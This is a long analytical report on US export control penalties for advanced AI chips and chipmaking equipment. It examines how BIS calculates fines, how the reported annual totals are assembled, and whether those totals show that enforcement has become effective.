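# Export Control Penalties as a Measure of Enforcement: What Fines Show About Controls on AI Hardware

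## Who enforces chip export controls and what the penalty totals are said to show

Export controls require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or buyer. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules. Companies that break them can face fines, which BIS totals by year.

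On July 14, 2026, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, cited that sum to the House Foreign Affairs Committee as evidence that enforcement had changed. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, testified that before the Trump administration, penalties were "anemic" and too many businesses treated export controls as "a cost of doing business" instead of a reason to behave differently. He said total penalties had grown "more than 18-fold", from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that by mid-July 2026 BIS had already imposed twice the administrative penalties of the whole previous year.

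Kessler made two claims. Anyone can check the first, about money, by adding up cases. The second is that firms that used to budget for fines have stopped doing so, and Kessler offered no evidence for it apart from the money. The eighteen-fold increase has since become the government's standard reply to criticism. The Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce repeated it in a joint statement in November. On December 3 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the same House committee, accused Kessler of failing to act on suspected chip smuggling into China. Commerce answered with the $16 million and the $324 million, as International Business Times reported in *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026), and added that the authorities had charged more than 300 individuals and five corporations with export violations. Neither dollar figure measures how many chips reached China, which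 was Mast's complaint.

### The agencies and what they can impose

BIS controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips are an example, since the same processor can help with a medical diagnosis or model a nuclear explosion. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) specify which items need a licence for which destinations and buyers. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive items covered by the EAR without a licence.

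The State Department licenses weapons and other military goods under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces economic sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular people, companies and governments. The Justice Department prosecutes deliberate violations of all these laws. BIS worked with six other agencies to develop and enforce the chip rules, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

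One set of sales can therefore produce several cases. Extreme Networks, a seller of networking equipment, filled 11 purchase orders for a Russian weapons manufacturer through its Russian subsidiary between 2018 and 2022. According to *DOJ’s First “Near-Miss” NPA* (Diaz Trade Law, 2026), the Justice Department settled the criminal side for about $976,000 in October 2026, and OFAC settled the sanctions side the same day. BIS agents had helped with the investigation. The Justice Department found the company's confession late, but OFAC accepted it as a voluntary disclosure.

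Sanctions range from a warning letter to twenty years in prison. The legal limits in the table below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page, and the counts come from its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Limit or form | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalty | BIS, nearly always by settlement | $374,474 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater | $108.1 million in 53 actions |
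| Criminal fine | A court | $1 million per violation | $84.0 million |
| Forfeiture | A court | Surrender of money or property tied to the crime | $81.5 million |
| Restitution | A court | Repayment to victims | $5.3 million |
| Prison | A court | 20 years | 2,668 months in all |
| Denial of export privileges | BIS | Up to 10 years after a conviction; temporary orders last up to 180 days and BIS can renew them | 29 orders after convictions |
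| Warning letter | BIS | No payment | 455 letters |

Only the actions in the first four rows bring in money, so only they can count toward a penalty total. Kessler described the $324 million as penalties "imposed by BIS", but the annual report labels the same figure "civil and criminal", so it includes sums ordered by judges. A denial order adds nothing to the total, though it may hurt an exporter more than a fine, because it bars the company from any transaction under the EAR and bars other businesses from joining it in one.

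The totals also cover every kind of export that BIS polices. Its list of fiscal 2025 convictions includes firearms bound for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela, a stolen-vehicle ring, and a heroin and fentanyl conspiracy that involved drones. Anyone studying AI chips has to separate the chip cases from the rest.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought up to $13 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips, shows how a chip investigation can move between agencies. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from the joint statement. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June BIS agents and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.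 The statement announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. BIS put seven entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Megaspeed, on the Entity List with effect from November 23, 2026, as International Business Times UK reported in *'Not to Stab Each Other'* (2026). After two years, the case, one of the most prominent suspected diversions of AI chips, has so far added nothing to any year's penalty total.

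### The rules on AI chips since 2022

Penalties depend on what counts as a violation, and that has changed nearly every year. The first rule, issued on October 7, 2022, covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Government Accountability Office noted that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the rule enforceable before the public-comment period ended so that buyers could not stockpile. New rules in October 2023 strengthened both sets of controls, which BIS described as limiting China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. In December 2024, BIS added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory AI chips depend on. It also extended the Export Administration Regulations to more goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*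 (2024).

The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 15, 2025 sorted all countries into three tiers, with a presumption of denial for those in the bottom tier, including China. A day later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories and packaging firms to check more carefully whose designs they were producing. In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the due diligence rule remained in place.

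BIS then both tightened and loosened the rules, as the chronology in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) shows. In April 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip that exporters could previously sell to China without a licence. In September it published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Less than two months later it suspended that rule during trade talks with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

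The biggest loosening came in January 2026, when BIS replaced its presumption of denial for some advanced chips with case-by-case review, provided the exporter met conditions on security, testing and production. By May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese companies across 21 licence applications, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November and RadarOnline reported in *Howard Lutnick Agrees to Testify on Nvidia After Subpoena Threat* (2026). But UDN's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定* reports that Kessler, at the July hearing, confirmed that some H200s had been delivered to China or Hong Kong and described the quantity as very small.

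The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026 and deals with computing power that Chinese companies rent. A company in China that cannot import a chip can still pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its software on one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity this way fell outside the Export Administration Regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

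Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing capacity. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve customers covered by the rule above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

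The November rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries for which AI chips already needed a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It gave chip factories fewer ways to show that a design from certain countries falls outside the controls, and it finally removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), oddly describes the agency's own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

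Rule changes affect comparisons of fines across years, because violations can become rarer when the rules loosen or more common when they tighten, even if no company changes its behaviour. Under BIS's earlier advice, renting a thousand H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer was not a violation, so it could not have led to a penalty, however much it helped the developer. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's claims about the legality of such past arrangements contestable. An H200 sale to China that BIS would presumably have refused in 2025 might get a licence in 2026.

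### Outputs, outcomes and the questions in between

Evaluators of government programmes distinguish output measures, which count what an agency does, from outcome measures, which track the change the agency exists to bring about. For a fire service, inspections are an output and fewer burned houses are an outcome. The annual report presents "three key statistics" as evidence of stronger enforcement in 2025: administrative penalties, court-ordered payments, and indictments, which rose from 112 to 162. All three are outputs, as are the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS carried out abroad in fiscal 2025, 54 of them before shipment and the rest after.

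Congress requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to describe in its annual report how its controls affect threats to national security. BIS wrote that the controls had a "positive impact" by ensuring that sensitive items "were not diverted to parties of concern". It gave no estimate of diversion, though it did report that it processes licences in 62 days on average. Its assurance is in tension with a case that the same report presents as a landmark, the indictment of three people for allegedly conspiring to send China $2.5 billion worth of servers made by Super Micro.

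The agency's enforcement record looks weaker when measured by Entity List additions than by fines. Fines rose while additions stopped. Miller & Chevalier counts 29 additions in October 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. In July, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, pressed Kessler on the lack of new Chinese names. CBS News's *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites sources who said the gap had lasted 18 months when Megaspeed's listing ended it, but the October 2025 additions make it closer to 13. Government training and outreach for exporters also slowed, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

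Four steps of reasoning connect a penalty total to the purpose of the chip controls, and the total has to support each one.

The penalty total is a poor substitute for a count of violations caught, because one large settlement can outweigh dozens of small ones. The total also leaves out leads that nobody has time to follow. Kessler also told the committee that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked for the unit's budget to go from $122 million to $301 million. Four unnamed people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of probes involving Nvidia chips had nearly stopped in 2025, the year of the $324 million in penalties, and that investigators had begun taking leads to the FBI. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called any allegation of interference "completely false".

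Kessler's remark about the cost of doing business bears on whether fewer violations were committed, but the penalty total is ambiguous on that question. If companies had become more careful, there would eventually be less to punish, and fines would fall. A rising total is equally consistent with BIS catching up on old offences and with offences spreading.

Penalty totals are weak evidence of whether fewer AI chips reached China, partly because smuggling is only one route. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened its December 3 hearing with a list of workarounds that included chip smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access, as Hendrix (2026) records in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Chips can also be sold legally under license. The fines that Kessler chose to mention did not involve finished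 AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, Cadence Design Systems $95 million over chip-design software, and Bosch $36 million over micro-electronics and automotive software. These cases may well matter for China's ability to make its own chips. But the only case on Kessler's list about finished AI chips was the Super Micro indictment, which brings in no money unless a conviction or settlement follows.

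The pace of AI development in China depends on the computing power Chinese developers can use from every source, including chips made in China, and on how much they get out of it. A fine on an American exporter can affect that pace only through the three earlier steps, usually years after the shipment that led to the fine.

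## How a single penalty is calculated

An annual penalty total is the sum of individual fines, and BIS has a lot of freedom in setting each one. Federal law caps the fine for each violation, and BIS applies its own settlement guidelines below that cap. Its officials decide how many violations to charge, how serious the conduct was, and how much to reduce the fine for a confession.

### From discovery to a charge

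A case can start with an investigation by BIS agents, a tip from another company, or a voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violation. Since September 2024, BIS has handled disclosures on two tracks, under *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). A company that has made minor errors, such as an immaterial mistake in an export filing, can combine a quarter's worth of them in one short report. BIS generally responds within 60 days, either with a warning letter or by saying it will take no action. A company that chooses to disclose a significant violation should notify BIS as soon as possible after finding it, and then has 180 days to send a full account, which BIS investigates.

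Few cases end in a fine. Under the settlement guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* of the EAR, officials can also close a case, refer it to the Justice Department, send a warning letter or settle for remedial steps without payment. M&M Wireless and three individuals, for instance, settled 94 violations, most of them for poor record-keeping, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report for fiscal 2025. BIS denied them export privileges for three years, suspended the denial and required them to take compliance training. Only ten of the 53 administrative actions in that report carried a fine. Nearly all the others were denial orders, mostly against people with criminal convictions or against Russian airlines.

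When BIS seeks a fine, it can send the company a proposed charging letter, which is a draft list of the alleged violations, and negotiate a settlement. Companies have a strong reason to settle, because those that refuse may face a formal charging letter alleging more violations and a hearing before an administrative law judge, where the penalty can exceed what the guidelines provide for.

BIS has some discretion over how many violations it charges. An exporter who misclassifies a product may ship it without a licence and then make two false statements in the export filing, committing three violations with one shipment. In cases that settle early, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction, but it reserves the right to charge all of them if settlement talks fail.

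### The statutory maximum

For each violation, BIS can impose a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by January 2025. The maximum for a whole case is the sum over all its violations:

maximum = Σ max($374,474, 2 × vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the value of the transaction behind violation i. BIS takes it from invoices and shipping documents. For leased goods it generally uses the value of the lease, so leasing out a server for a year exposes a company to a smaller penalty than selling it would.

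The fixed amount per violation and twice the transaction value are equal when a transaction is worth $187,237. The total maximum depends only on the number of violations if each transaction is worth less than that, and only on their combined value if each is worth more. A $10 million sale carries a maximum of $20 million whether the exporter ships it in one load or in ten equal ones. If the exporter splits it into 100 loads of $100,000, the maximum rises to $37.4 million.

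The case of Exyte, a German engineering company, illustrates the formula on a modest scale. Between March 2021 and March 2022, its Shanghai affiliate had a Chinese distributor deliver 884 flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar parts to the Beijing subsidiary of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which was on the Entity List. The parts were already in China, but moving items covered by the EAR to a listed buyer within a country also requires a licence. BIS charged 13 violations on goods worth $2,850,030. Twice that value is $5,700,060, the maximum given by Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings. The fixed amount for 13 violations would have been lower, at $4.9 million. If some of the 13 transfers were worth less than $187,237, the true maximum was a little higher, because the law applies the larger of the two amounts to each violation separately. Exyte had disclosed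 the transfers itself, and in January 2026 it settled for $1.5 million.

Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing machines, paid the maximum penalty in a case over ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company had been discussing since spring 2020 how to finish some machines in South Korea, in case the US government restricted customers such as SMIC. On September 25, 2020, BIS informed Applied that it needed a licence to send SMIC such equipment. The next day a manager told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. Workers in Massachusetts then partly built the machines, a Korean subsidiary completed and tested them, and Applied sent them to SMIC without a licence.

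BIS charged the company with 54 such shipments and two attempts, valued the equipment at $126,250,150 and imposed a fine of exactly twice that, $252,500,300. Applied's trade staff had reasoned that assembly in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods. BIS rejected this reasoning because substantial transformation is a customs concept that does not appear in the EAR. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to its "misunderstanding" of the regulations. That may be so, but the company knew that SMIC was a restricted customer, since it applied for more than 100 licences to ship to SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022. Another law firm's briefing on Mondaq describes maximum penalties as uncommon, since BIS settles most cases for less, and often much less.

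Cadence, the chip-design software company, was fined even more per dollar of sales. It agreed to pay $95,312,000 on sales of $45,305,317, which is more than double. BIS could do this only because the law makes the comparison separately for each violation. At least some of the 61 violations must have involved transactions below $187,237, so the fixed sum applied to them.

For AI hardware, the maximum will usually be twice the value of the transaction, since a single server full of AI chips can cost more than $187,237. If BIS charged a company over the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in the March 2026 indictment, the maximum would be at least $5 billion.

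### The base penalty and its adjustments

When BIS settles a case, it starts from a base penalty that depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious", meaning serious enough to call for a strong response. The table gives the ceiling for each combination, with a small sale and a large sale as examples.

| Type of case | Base penalty | On a $10,000 sale | On a $1 million sale |
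|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the transaction value | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | Up to the transaction value | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the statutory maximum | $187,237 | $1 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | Up to the statutory maximum | $374,474 | $2 million |

Self-disclosure halves the ceiling in every case. A finding that the violation is egregious doubles the ceiling for the $1 million sale and multiplies it by 37 for the $10,000 sale. The director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement decides whether a violation is egregious and, since 2024, has not needed the assistant secretary's agreement. The director mainly considers whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how much the export harmed or could have harmed national security or foreign policy.

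The case of Haas Automation, a machine-tool maker, shows how much a finding that a case is egregious matters when sales are small. BIS charged Haas with 42 violations, nearly all for helping parts for computer-controlled machines reach listed buyers in Russia and China. The parts were worth about $29,254 in total, and the base penalty for a non-egregious case could not have exceeded that amount. Yet Haas agreed in January 2025 to pay $1.5 million, so BIS must either have judged the case egregious or have raised the base penalty about fifty-fold for other reasons. The fine was still less than a tenth of the legal maximum, which was $15.7 million for 42 violations at a fixed sum each.

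BIS then raises or lowers the base penalty. Wilful conduct and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation count against a company. Prompt correction, exceptional cooperation and the likelihood that BIS would have granted a licence count in its favour. The company's size, record and compliance programme can count for or against it. The likelihood of a licence could matter for AI chips, because BIS now reviews some chip sales to China case by case, so a company that didn't apply can more easily argue that it would have received a licence.

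The guidelines no longer attach percentages to any of these factors. Until September 2024, a first offence could qualify for a reduction of up to 25 percent. BIS said it removed the percentages because companies had come to treat them as entitlements. The change gave officials more discretion and made it harder for outsiders to work out how a fine was calculated.

The same 2024 rule removed the dollar caps on base penalties for non-egregious cases. Previously, the base penalty could not exceed $125,000 for a disclosed violation or $250,000 for an undisclosed one. BIS gave the example of a $100 million transaction, for which a disclosed, non-egregious violation would have carried a base penalty of at most $125,000. In 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then the assistant secretary for export enforcement, had already told staff to seek "significantly higher penalties", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg,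 a trade law firm. He also ended settlements in which companies neither admitted nor denied the conduct.

The Bosch settlement shows the 2024 change most clearly. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of Bosch's German subsidiaries sold Huawei about $72.4 million of automotive software and tiny motion and pressure sensors, all from outside the United States. BIS had jurisdiction under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends the EAR to some foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) traces the violations to an email of August 25, 2020, in which a compliance employee confused this rule with a separate one about the share of American parts in a product. For most of the period, Bosch's export-control team in the United States consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on export controls part-time.

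Several outsiders warned Bosch. A packaging contractor wrote in September 2020 that transfers to Huawei might be illegal. When a Bosch compliance officer asked one subsidiary for details of its production lines that month, an executive replied that he was "looking for every minute I can spare the team" during the global chip shortage. In June 2023 a prospective supplier explained the rule again and pointed to BIS's $300 million fine against the hard drive maker Seagate for selling to Huawei. Bosch's managers decided that the supplier was unsuitable, and the company's sales to Huawei continued for another 15 months.

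Bosch eventually stopped the sales, reported them and cooperated. BIS charged 109 violations and fined the company $36,184,680, exactly half the value of the goods. Dibble and McBride (2026), in *DOJ Issues First Corporate Enforcement Policy Declination*, infer that BIS treated the case as non-egregious and self-disclosed, for which the maximum is half the value. Holland & Knight (2026) likewise reports a 50 percent reduction for disclosure and cooperation. The guidelines also direct officials to consider whether a company ignored warning signs. Bosch ignored many, so BIS could easily have defended an egregious finding, which would have raised the maximum to at least $72.4 million even after disclosure.

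The old caps would have limited the fine for 109 disclosed violations to $13.6 million, or $125,000 each. Bosch's fine was more than two and a half times that. Kessler presented it as a sign of the new administration's resolve, but the formula behind it took effect four months before that administration took office. The change in formula probably explains much less of the Cadence and Applied Materials fines. Both were at or near the legal maximum, which suggests that BIS judged the cases egregious, and the old caps never applied to egregious cases.

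### Suspension and credit

BIS may collect less than the fine it announces. It can suspend part of a fine because the company cannot afford it, or because another agency is also charging the company for the same conduct. It suspended half of Cadence's penalty, $47,656,000, until the company paid its criminal penalty to the Justice Department. Unicat Catalyst Technologies, which sold industrial catalysts bound for Iran, agreed to a fine of $391,183, the full value of the goods, but BIS credited whatever the company paid the Treasury's sanctions office in a parallel case. BIS still counts suspended and credited amounts in full when it reports its fines. Its ten fines for fiscal 2025 add up to the reported $108.1 million only with those amounts included.

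The Justice Department and BIS each gave Bosch credit for payments to the other. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute on condition that Bosch give up its pre-tax profit on the sales, $11,430,098. The department deducted $7,829,069 for money that Bosch was paying to BIS, which left $3,601,029. BIS suspended $3,601,029 of its own $36,184,680 fine as credit for that payment. Bosch therefore owed BIS $32,583,651 and the Justice Department $3,601,029, a total equal to the original BIS fine. Dibble and McBride put the combined bill higher, at roughly $40 million.

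Settlements often impose obligations as well as fines. Applied Materials must audit its compliance in two successive years, and BIS has suspended a three-year denial of its export privileges on condition that it pays the fine and completes the audits. Losing those privileges would be serious for a company that earned about 90 percent of its revenue abroad at the time of the violations.

### Fines compared with the value of the goods

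In the table below, the share of the maximum is exact for Haas and Applied Materials and a range for Cadence. For the other four companies, BIS published only the total value of the goods, so the true maximum may be higher and the share somewhat lower.

| Company and date of settlement | Goods and buyer | Violations | Value of goods | Fine | Fine ÷ value | Share of legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
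| GlobalFoundries, Nov 2024 | Silicon wafers to a listed Chinese chip company | 74 | $17,101,679 | $500,000 | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| Andritz, July 2025 | Refiner plates to Russia | 36 | $3,154,794 | $1,577,397 | 0.50 | 12% |
| Bosch, June 2026 | Sensors and car software to Huawei | 109 | $72,369,361 | $36,184,680 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Exyte, Jan 2026 | Factory parts to SMIC | 13 | $2,850,030 | $1,500,000 | 0.53 | 26% |
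| Applied Materials, Feb 2026 | Ion implanters to SMIC | 56 | $126,250,150 | $252,500,300 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | 61 | $45,305,317 | $95,312,000 | 2.10 | 84–100% |
| Haas, Jan 2025 | Machine parts to listed buyers in Russia and China | 42 | $29,254 | $1,500,000 | 51.3 | 10% |

GlobalFoundries shipped nearly 600 times as much as Haas by value, but Haas's fine was three times as large. Haas therefore paid about 1,750 times as much per dollar of goods. A government could learn almost nothing from the fines about how many controlled goods had reached forbidden buyers.

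Penalties also correspond poorly to military importance. BIS described Cadence's customer, China's National University of Defense Technology, as critical to the modernisation of Chinese nuclear weapons. Yet Cadence paid a rate only slightly higher than the one for ion implanters sold to a commercial chipmaker, because the legal maximum limited both penalties. Haas's machine parts fall into the EAR's catch-all category for goods that the control list does not name. The calculation includes harm to national security, but it also includes the company's state of mind, its candour and the number of shipments, so two companies could send the same machine to the same factory and pay very different fines.

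The fixed sum can also produce oddly low penalties for expensive goods. BIS fined Hallewell Ventures $374,474, the fixed sum, for sending a Bombardier Global 7500 business jet from the Maldives to Russia without a licence. A jet of that type costs tens of millions of dollars, so a maximum set at twice its value would have been far higher.

### The lag from conduct to penalty

In the three 2026 settlements, the fine came 21 months to nearly four years after the last violation and about five years or more after the first.

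| Company | Violations | Settlement | Time since first violation | Time since last violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte | March 8, 2021 to March 24, 2022 | January 7, 2026 | 4 years 10 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Applied Materials | November 8, 2020 to July 18, 2022 | February 11, 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 3 years 7 months |
| Bosch | September 16, 2020 to September 26, 2024 | June 16, 2026 | 5 years 9 months | 1 year 9 months |

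The lag was longer still for Teledyne FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras, which agreed in February 2026 to pay $1 million in a case that included valuation errors going back at least to 2013, according to a third briefing on Mondaq (2026). BIS's annual report gives the dates of the orders but not of the shipments for GlobalFoundries, Haas, Cadence and Andritz, so readers cannot tell from it when the penalized conduct took place.

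The violations in the Exyte and Applied Materials cases all happened before the first AI chip rule of October 2022 and concerned the Entity List, so neither fine is evidence of how well companies obey the chip rules. If chip cases move at the same speed, fines for servers that smugglers diverted in 2024 would mostly come between 2026 and 2030.

The delay can also push a case past the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing it. The limit is five years for violations of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the EAR. The oldest violations alleged against Applied Materials and Bosch were more than five years old when the companies settled. A company under investigation can sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline. BIS may reduce the fine of a company that signs one when asked, but it does not hold a refusal against a company. Bosch also promised in its settlement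 not to raise the deadline as a defence.

In April 2024, Congress doubled the time limit for bringing cases under the two main US sanctions laws to ten years (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024), but it did not extend the limit under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Treasury can therefore penalize a sale to Iran for five years after BIS has lost the power to bring its own case under the 2018 law.

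In April 2026, Representatives Ryan Mackenzie and Joaquin Castro proposed a bill to close that gap, announced in *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026). The bill would give the government ten years to bring either a civil or a criminal case. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44 to 0 that month, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 8202* (2026), and in June Mackenzie offered the same text as an amendment to a larger bill. Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced a companion bill in August. Under the Senate text, BIS would meet the deadline by issuing a charging letter within ten years.

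A longer deadline would help with cases like Megaspeed's, where investigators have to follow servers through several countries and shell companies. It would also weaken the link between a year's fines and that year's conduct, because BIS could bring charges over a 2026 shipment as late as 2036 and collect the fine even later.

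## How annual totals are added up and compared

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes enough detail for outsiders to break down its totals. The appendices to its fiscal 2025 annual report list every administrative order and every sentence from its investigations, apart from two that courts sealed. Two cases, one about chip-design software and the other about helicopters in the Philippines, accounted for almost nine-tenths of the money.

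### The fiscal 2025 total, case by case

The ten administrative fines on the list add up to the reported total, but the court-ordered sums don't match exactly. The criminal fines fall $1,000 short of the reported total and the forfeitures about $554,000 short, perhaps because of the sealed cases. Restitution matches only if one leaves out $451,000 that a court ordered a single defendant to pay. These discrepancies are small relative to the overall sum of $278.8 million. In February, the assistant secretary in charge of enforcement gave a House subcommittee the same amounts (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

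| Fiscal 2025, $ million | Reported | Cadence | Helicopter case | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalties | 108.1 | 95.3 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Criminal fines | 84.0 | 78.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Forfeiture | 81.5 | 0 | 70.2 | 11.3 |
| Restitution | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Total | 278.8 | 173.8 | 75.3 | 29.7 |

Cadence accounts for 88 percent of the administrative penalties and 93 percent of the criminal fines. The Chinese military university that bought Cadence's design tools was on the Entity List and used the name Central South CAD Center. The tools were in the lightest control categories, so the sales were illegal mainly because of who the buyer was. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know the customer's real identity, and that it exported to a related organisation after its lawyers had spotted the connection and worked to drop the customer.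 Cadence pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy. In August 2025, nine days after the BIS order, a court sentenced it to three years' probation and a $78.5 million fine.

Most of the forfeiture comes from one man, John Walker, whom a court sentenced in June 2025 to 405 months in prison and ordered to give up $70.2 million. BIS summarises the case as "Helicopter parts to the Philippines", but none of the counts it lists against Walker or Hansen Helicopters, a company the court sentenced the same day, is an export offence. The counts include aircraft fraud, money laundering and 68 counts of employing a mechanic who had no mechanic's certificate. BIS can fairly take credit for its agents' part in the investigation, but the $70.2 million is not evidence of how well exporters obey the EAR.

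Without these two cases, about $30 million remains. The other 62 defendants owe a total of $321,000 in criminal fines, less than the $488,600 that courts imposed in all of fiscal 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2022 Annual Report*. Of the 63 convictions that BIS describes, 28 involve firearms, gun parts or ammunition, and one is for distributing unregistered pesticides. Only one individual's entry mentions chipmaking equipment, that of Lin Chen, who sent some to a Chinese company on the Entity List and received four months in prison and a $5,000 fine.

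No fine or conviction on the list concerns AI chips, unless one of the sealed cases does. Peters pointed the subcommittee to recent indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida over smuggled AI chips.

### From $279 million to $324 million

Kessler's $324 million is supposed to cover calendar 2025. The annual report splits it into $108 million of administrative penalties and $216 million of court-ordered sums. The $108 million matches the fiscal-year figure, which is odd because fiscal 2025 began in October 2024 and shares only nine months with the calendar year. Four of the ten fiscal-year fines, worth $4.4 million, date from November and December 2024. A calendar-year total would exclude them, so BIS would have needed roughly $4 million of new fines between October and December 2025 to reach $108 million.

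Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) put civil penalties at over $258 million for the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, from October 2025 to mid-April 2026. Applied Materials, Exyte and Teledyne FLIR, which all settled in January or February 2026, account for $255 million of that, leaving a little over $3 million for everyone else.

A simpler explanation that fits both numbers is that BIS took its fiscal-year sums, added a Cadence forfeiture missing from the appendix, and labelled the result "calendar year 2025". Courts commonly make offenders forfeit the proceeds of a crime, and BIS valued the goods in the Cadence case at $45.3 million. Adding that to the $170.8 million in fiscal-year court-ordered sums gives $216.1 million, which matches the calendar-year figure. BIS has not explained the figures, so this is an inference from arithmetic. If it is right, the year Kessler called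 2025 began in October 2024, and $4.4 million of fines count in both of the years he compared.

That overlap matters for the 2024 total but barely affects the 2025 total. WorldECR (2025) describes three of the 2024 fines: $5.8 million for TE Connectivity, an electronics maker that had reported itself; $3.3 million for a Californian exporter of transistors to Russia; and $180,000 for a New York solder company. Together with the fines on GlobalFoundries and Unicat, they total $10.2 million, close to the $10 million that BIS reports for the whole calendar year. The four fines from November and December 2024 make up 43 percent of the $10.2 million.

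Kessler's "more than 18-fold" is true but understates the increase, because the 2025 total of $324 million is about 20 times the 2024 total of $16 million. An 18-fold rise would need a 2024 total of about $18 million. The more serious problem is that the annual report compares penalties BIS "imposed" in 2025 with penalties "collected" in 2024, which are different quantities.

### Money imposed and money paid

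The suspended half of Cadence's fine, Unicat's credit, and the suspended parts of the fines for the transistor exporter ($1.5 million) and Haas ($9,000) add up to $49.6 million. The ten companies therefore owed BIS at most $58.5 million of its $108.1 million total.

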